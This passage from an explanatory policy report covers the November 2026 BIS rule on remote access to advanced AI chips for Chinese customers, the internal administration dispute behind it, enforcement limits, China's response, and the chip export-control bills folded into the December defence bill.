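Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth all wanted tougher action against diversion, but Lutnick resisted. Axios based its account on six high-level sources who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them.

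White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025, the sources said. Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May 2026 and again in August, but the Commerce Department did not follow through. One official said Lutnick had previously met Trump privately to change his mind. When other officials warned Kessler about Megaspeed, he replied that the decision was Lutnick's.

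Officials took the argument to Trump on the afternoon of 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. In the White House Situation Room earlier that day, Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported tighter controls. Lutnick warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them to "get it done", but outside the Oval Office Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

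The Commerce Department said the confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick never happened. Most of the details come from unnamed officials, some of whom plainly disliked Lutnick, and he and Bessent had been rivals since both sought to become treasury secretary in 2024. The disagreement is much better established, because Bessent described it on CNBC on 13 November. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, and that "Commerce has the pen."

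Bessent evidently thought the trade truce with China could survive tighter chip controls, but Lutnick did not. Bessent had also negotiated the truce, so the dispute was not simply between officials who wanted trade and officials who cared about security.

Trump would not say who was right, even after BIS released the rule. "If you did do something, you could have a blow-up with China," he told reporters on 16 November (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). He said he understood "both sides" and would make a decision. Tang took the remark to suggest that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to protect relations with Beijing. Tang's reading fits Axios's account and supports the Democrats' complaint that the administration was holding back security measures to preserve the truce.

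The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Trump had approved action twice before the affair became public, and officials are unlikely to have written all 132 pages in the eleven days after the Oval Office meeting. But doing nothing became much harder to defend once newspapers were asking why nobody had acted against Megaspeed.

### What the rule requires

The main part of the rule deals with data centres that serve Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule depends on where the customer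 is based and applies to data centres anywhere, although Johnson wrote that it covers data centres in the embargoed countries.

Computing power counts as significant if the chips involved have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. That is about 333 of Nvidia's B200s or 750 of its older H200s. At the price implied by ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, 333 B200s would cost about $23 million. The cluster itself would have more than 100 times the threshold TPP.

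An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing chips between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made servers, however small a share of the server's value they make up.

In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 position that remote computing was outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule keeps at least part of that position, because it controls the chips according to how someone will use them rather than treating the rental of remote access as an export. BIS could therefore act without waiting for Lawler's remote-access bill.

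That approach is legally weaker for chips already abroad. If an operator starts renting more of them to a Chinese company, nothing crosses a border, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, which its rules cover. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable", so an operator might challenge them.

The data-centre requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat as training advanced AI models.

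#### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. In November, Lutnick was commerce secretary and Rubio held both of the other posts.

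Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the shipments are reported. Stan wrote that the reports are monthly, and according to Morrison Foerster, the company that exports or transfers the chips must file them. An American cloud company can therefore keep sending chips to its data centre in Singapore while a local competitor waits for a licence. BIS may reasonably consider the American company easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives that company a commercial advantage.

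The new requirement would apply to many shipments like those of Aivres, the California server maker linked to China's Inspur. Aivres can still buy Nvidia chips in California, but it now needs a licence to send them to a Malaysian-owned data centre, because the exemption depends on who receives the chips.

#### Chip design and manufacture

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and try to have a foreign factory make it by ordering through a company in a third country. BIS already required factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer, or in some cases its parent company, is in a place where AI chip exports need a licence. The change does not affect designers that BIS has approved or authorised.

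For example, a start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced chip for something other than AI may now find it harder to get the chip made. The factory may have fewer ways to prove what the chip is for, because Singapore is on the list of five countries.

#### The end of the AI diffusion rule

BIS also formally repealed most of Biden's AI diffusion rule, including its entry for model weights. It restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and kept the worldwide reach of its rule on AI chips made abroad with American technology. The new rule is much narrower than the diffusion rule because it names only five more countries and focuses on Chinese customers.

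Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. BIS could also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent runs a data centre in Johor. It lawfully imported 1,000 B200s in early 2026, when it didn't need a licence, and rents 400 of them to a developer in Beijing that is training a language model.

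The 400 chips have a combined TPP of about 14.4 million, which is over the limit. The company was already providing this service before BIS published the rule, so it has 90 days to get a licence. It could also cut the rental to 333 chips, which would bring the total just under 12 million.

BIS says the company will "face future export restrictions" if it carries on without a licence. The company could then find it very hard to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, although American officials would not come to Johor to shut down the machines there.

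Suppose the company had been renting out only 300 chips, a total of 10.8 million, and the Beijing developer asked for another 100 in March 2027. The company would need a licence before agreeing, even though all the chips were already in its building.

The company also wants to import 500 more B200s for Malaysian hospitals. Its American supplier now needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. The supplier must also investigate the data centre's customers and their owners, and would probably learn about the developer in Beijing.

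| Change to the original example | Licence needed for the Chinese customer? | Licence needed to import more B200s? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer rents 300 chips | No | Yes |
| It rents 200 chips at each of two linked sites | Yes | Yes |
| The customer uses the chips only to recommend products to shoppers | No | Yes |
| An American company owns the data centre | Yes | Not for Malaysia itself, if the shipments are reported, but yes if the chips will serve the Chinese customer |
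| A Chinese company owns the data centre | Yes | Yes, as before November |

BIS will consider licences for Chinese customers case by case, so the Malaysian company might be allowed to keep renting out all 400 chips.

### When the rule takes effect

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register, its official journal. Tang reported on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately, but BIS only made the text available for public inspection that day. BIS's press release is dated 15 November.

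Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies significant computing power have a 90-day grace period, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027. The rule gives this period only to those data centres, although Johnson described it as applying to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. A supplier sending new chips to Malaysia therefore can't wait until February to get a licence. Some shipments that were already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period.

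An operator must obtain its licence by the deadline, not just apply for one. If BIS is slow, a company that applied in December could still miss the deadline.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. It can revise the rule afterwards, and the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January, so American negotiators could offer to soften the rule before existing data centres have to comply.

### Will the Commerce Department enforce it?

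BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line".

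Commerce still has to run the system, handling licence applications with other departments and investigating violations. As of 11 November, it had not added a company to the Entity List in more than a year, according to Axios. The rule also sets no presumption of denial for data centres with Chinese customers, so officials who want to avoid a clash with Beijing could approve many of the applications, as they had for the H200.

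The data-centre requirement would be difficult to enforce, even for an agency eager to do so. It depends on what suppliers and operators know about their customers, and a Chinese company could rent through an intermediary with no obvious link to China. The company could also rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators. Those 3,000 chips would be useful for running finished AI models, but much less so for training a single large one, which requires chips to exchange data very quickly.

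The exemption for recommender systems creates another problem. ByteDance wouldn't need a licence under the data-centre requirement to rent thousands of B200s for recommending TikTok videos, but it could then use some of those chips to train a language model. The operator would have to monitor what its customer was computing to catch this, which many customers would resist.

The five-country requirement should be easier to enforce because BIS can examine an application before the chips leave. It also covers Malaysia and Singapore, the two countries in the Megaspeed case. But a broker can lie on an application, and smugglers could move to a country that isn't on the list. White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton said the rule would help direct advanced chips to American AI companies instead of "Chinese shell companies". That seems plausible for large new data centres but much less certain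 for chips already abroad.

### How China responded

China did not immediately start the trade war that Lutnick had predicted. Five days after the rule took effect, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports, though it could have retaliated quickly by letting the ban return in late November. The extension may have been a response to the American extension on the affiliates rule, so it doesn't show that Chinese leaders accepted the new restrictions. They could also be waiting to see how many licences BIS grants.

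Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had doubted that Beijing would react strongly. He told Waldvogel and colleagues that China's leaders wanted to keep up with American AI companies, but that the more influential officials wanted to build up the domestic chip industry and end the country's reliance on Nvidia. Those officials would see the loss of rented Nvidia chips as another reason for Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. China's AI developers would probably be less pleased, since they were short of computing power.

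### Did Trump and Xi discuss chips in November?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. It is unclear whether they discussed the rule. On the way to Asia, Trump had said they had "some very important things to discuss", without mentioning chips. Bessent and Lutnick were travelling with him.

The AI remarks that Xinhua published were about security risks and cooperation, though Ng reported from Shenzhen that technology disputes lingered. Xi had an obvious reason to complain about a rule aimed at Chinese companies, and Trump had said three days earlier that he had not yet decided, which left him room to respond. But the meeting produced no known agreement on chips.

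## What happened to the bills after the midterm elections?

Congress had not passed any of the chip bills by 7 December 2026, but they were much closer to becoming law than in September. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December. Trump had not publicly backed the bills, and he or the negotiators could still weaken or remove them.

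### How the Nvidia scandal helped the bills

Reports of Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent emerged in early November, as Congress was about to return to the defence bill. Lawmakers and advocates soon said the news made chip legislation more likely to pass, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress". Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) also quoted a Senate aide who said Republicans were keen to add new restrictions to the defence bill. Johnson did not commit to a particular bill, but his support removed one likely obstacle because a speaker has a lot of control over what the House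 votes on.

By 24 November, so many Republicans were signalling support that Talking Points Memo thought a bill might pass with a veto-proof majority.

Republican Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, also claimed public support, saying on 5 December that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips. That slightly overstates the survey he was citing, described in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). In the survey, 57% supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36% opposed them. On a more general question, 64% agreed that chip trade policy should put military security ahead of foreign sales.

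### Why Scott's approval mattered

Scott's committee handles export controls. Committee leaders usually get an informal say over the parts of the defence bill in their area, so a chairman who objects can often keep out a measure that would win a vote. In June, Elizabeth Warren and other members of the committee had called for a markup, a session to amend and vote on the chip legislation, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

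Politico reported on 3 December that Scott had signalled his support "for the first time", according to Political Wire. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his approval was the last the bills needed to go into the package.

Scott approved the bills shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said at the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The bills would not block all advanced chips, since Commerce could still license H200s for China.

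### What the package contained

The descriptions from early December differ in several ways from the bills that senators introduced.

| Bill | As introduced in the Senate | As reported in December |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban on the most powerful chips with no end date; Congress gets notice of other licences but cannot block them | Ban for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block other licences; new language on remote access |
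| Chip Security Act | Location checks on every advanced chip exported | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | Allies get 150 days to match American controls; officials refuse licences to service listed tools | Allies still get 150 days; companies may service restricted tools with American permission |

The language on remote access came from Republican Senator Dave McCormick. The Senate package in September did not include Michael Lawler's remote access bill, and it is unclear how closely McCormick's text follows Lawler's bill. If McCormick's text gives BIS clear authority over rented computing power, it would strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

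The 30-day window could be the most important change for H200 sales unless, as in the House version, Congress can block a licence only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The change to the MATCH Act helps ASML, whose engineers could keep repairing machines in China if Washington allowed it. If officials refused nearly all applications, the effect would be close to that of the original ban, but reviewing them case by case would give Commerce back some of the discretion that the bill's sponsors wanted to take away.

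Warren, who backs all three bills, summed them up as "Don't send chips to China", don't send the equipment to make them, and tag any chip that leaves the United States. Her summary fairly describes what she wants, but the package bans only the most powerful chips, and only for a limited time.

### The steps left before a law

The House had passed its defence bill in July, but the full Senate had not passed one by mid-October. By December, leaders of the two chambers were preparing a joint text, which lets both vote on the same bill without first passing separate ones. Bloomberg expected them to release it within days, according to Faisal. On 5 December, Banks still described the export controls as something "we're about to do in the Senate NDAA".

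Both chambers then had to pass the text, and Senate Democrats had enough votes to block it, as they had done with the defence bill in July. If the text kept the SAVE America Act, the voting rules the House had added, many Democrats who wanted the chip controls would have had a strong reason to vote against the whole bill.

Time was also short. Every unfinished bill dies when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, so Congress would have to send him the defence bill by about 22 December to be sure he couldn't block it by simply not signing it, and earlier to have a realistic chance of overriding a veto.

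### Did Huang really change his mind?

Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration at the end of September to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Two months later, at the Senate hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, and asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, which left it unclear how much of the legislation he supported.

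In a written statement on 1 December, Jensen Huang warned two House committees that restricting American suppliers could give rivals such as Huawei a protected home market. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared this with his Senate statement for 3 December and found that he had left the warning out. Huang added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

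Huang went further in person, telling Scott that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were "being smuggled". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had long denied the smuggling and had never before acknowledged it publicly. His statement weakened one of the easiest arguments against the Chip Security Act, that nobody had shown chips were being smuggled.

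Nvidia had also announced on 30 November that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI computing power, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips for audits by the American government, so Nvidia would be asking some of its customers for roughly what the bill would require of exporters. Huang told senators that not every customer or country would accept it. The industry had made the same argument against the bill, but customers' resistance now gives Nvidia a reason to want a law. If only Nvidia insists on tracking, its customers can switch to AMD, but a law would bind both companies.

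Huang conceded less on sales to China. He still argued that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government allowed it. Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, called this position "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But his position is compatible with the package, which leaves the H200 open to licensing.

His general support for export controls was not new either. When he met the Banking Committee's Republicans a year earlier, he said, "I've said repeatedly that we support export control" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also now had little to lose by supporting the bills, since it could not sell Blackwell chips to China anyway, had stopped shipping H200s there, and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The change was that Nvidia no longer seemed willing to fight the bills in public.

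### How the inquiries affected the bills

The House Foreign Affairs and China committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 12 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Brian Mast, who chairs Foreign Affairs, said afterwards that their accounts did not match and that he believed Teter more. Lawmakers' trust in Nvidia matters for the legislation because much of the existing system relies on what sellers know about their customers and choose to report. Huang told the Senate hearing that "knowing your end users is a real problem". Location checks would give officials some evidence that does not depend on what companies report.

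Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and sponsor of the Chip Security Act, called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg". Political Wire reported that he would pursue an Nvidia inquiry even if it implicated Trump. That could hurt his bill, since Trump might be less willing to sign it if he thought Cotton's investigation was targeting him.

The Banking Committee also wanted testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 3 December it authorised a subpoena in case he failed to appear at a hearing on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Thom Tillis, the Republican who proposed it, said Lutnick's earlier reluctance had "cost him two more holds for Commerce positions", meaning that senators would delay confirming two of the department's nominees. Lutnick promised to attend. Congress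 might already have voted on the defence bill by the time of the hearing, so his testimony seemed more likely to affect how Commerce carried out a new law than the law's contents.

The pressure may already have changed Commerce's behaviour. By 3 December it had blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of them with Megaspeed in their names. Opponents of the bills could cite this and the November rule as signs that Commerce was dealing with the problem without a new law, though their argument would be stronger if Commerce had acted before the scandal. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but the case for the bills doesn't depend on Nvidia's guilt, since smugglers can get chips from law-abiding suppliers.

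### Why Trump's silence mattered

On the day of the hearing, White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton said the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American companies. His statement described Trump's policy but did not endorse the bills. Trump had promised on 20 November to impose "tremendous penalties" on companies that put data centres in other countries, but he gave no details and said he had not briefed his own officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). He was describing action he would take himself rather than limits that Congress would place on him.

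Trump's silence made it easier for Republicans to support the bills, since they weren't openly defying him, but he could still object at the last minute. Republican leaders had good reason to want his answer before a vote, since a veto would hold up the whole defence bill and force their members to choose between it and the president. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, thought his party's interest might fade if Trump pushed against the legislation. Even then, he told Politico, "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and a number of the Banking Committee's Republicans would keep up the pressure on Nvidia. The title "Chairman" suggests that he expected Democrats to run the committee in the new Congress. If he was right and the current bill failed, Trump might face a stricter one in 2027.

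Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thought Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because Trump wanted more military spending and money for the Iran war. This is plausible but a little too confident, since Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and it became law only because Congress overrode him. If every senator voted, an override in 2026 would need 20 Republicans as well as all 47 members of the Democratic caucus.

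### How the bills could still fail

Trump would not need a veto to stop the bills if he could persuade Republican leaders to drop them first. Something similar happened to the GAIN AI Act in 2025, when negotiators dropped it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Only the Senate had adopted it, because the House had already passed its own defence bill when John Moolenaar introduced the House version on 30 October.

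The bills were in a stronger position this time. House committees had approved versions of all three, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include them, and Nvidia's lobbyists had lost much of their credibility. But an agreement among leaders is easier to undo than a vote, and the GAIN AI Act had also looked fairly safe after the Senate passed it.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected "policy concessions" in which lawmakers would get more control over chips and Trump would get Huang back at Nvidia. Scott was more optimistic, telling Fox News on 7 December that he was confident the three bills could pass that month, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

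Negotiators could also keep all three bills but make their requirements easier to avoid, as they had begun to do with the servicing rules. The MATCH Act was probably the most vulnerable to this, because the Dutch government was still campaigning against it and its costs would fall partly on allies. Commerce would have to write the detailed rules for location checks, and could do so slowly or leniently.

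Even the ban on Blackwell chips might not outlast this administration. If it began when Trump signed the bill in late December 2026 and lasted only the minimum 18 months, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office.
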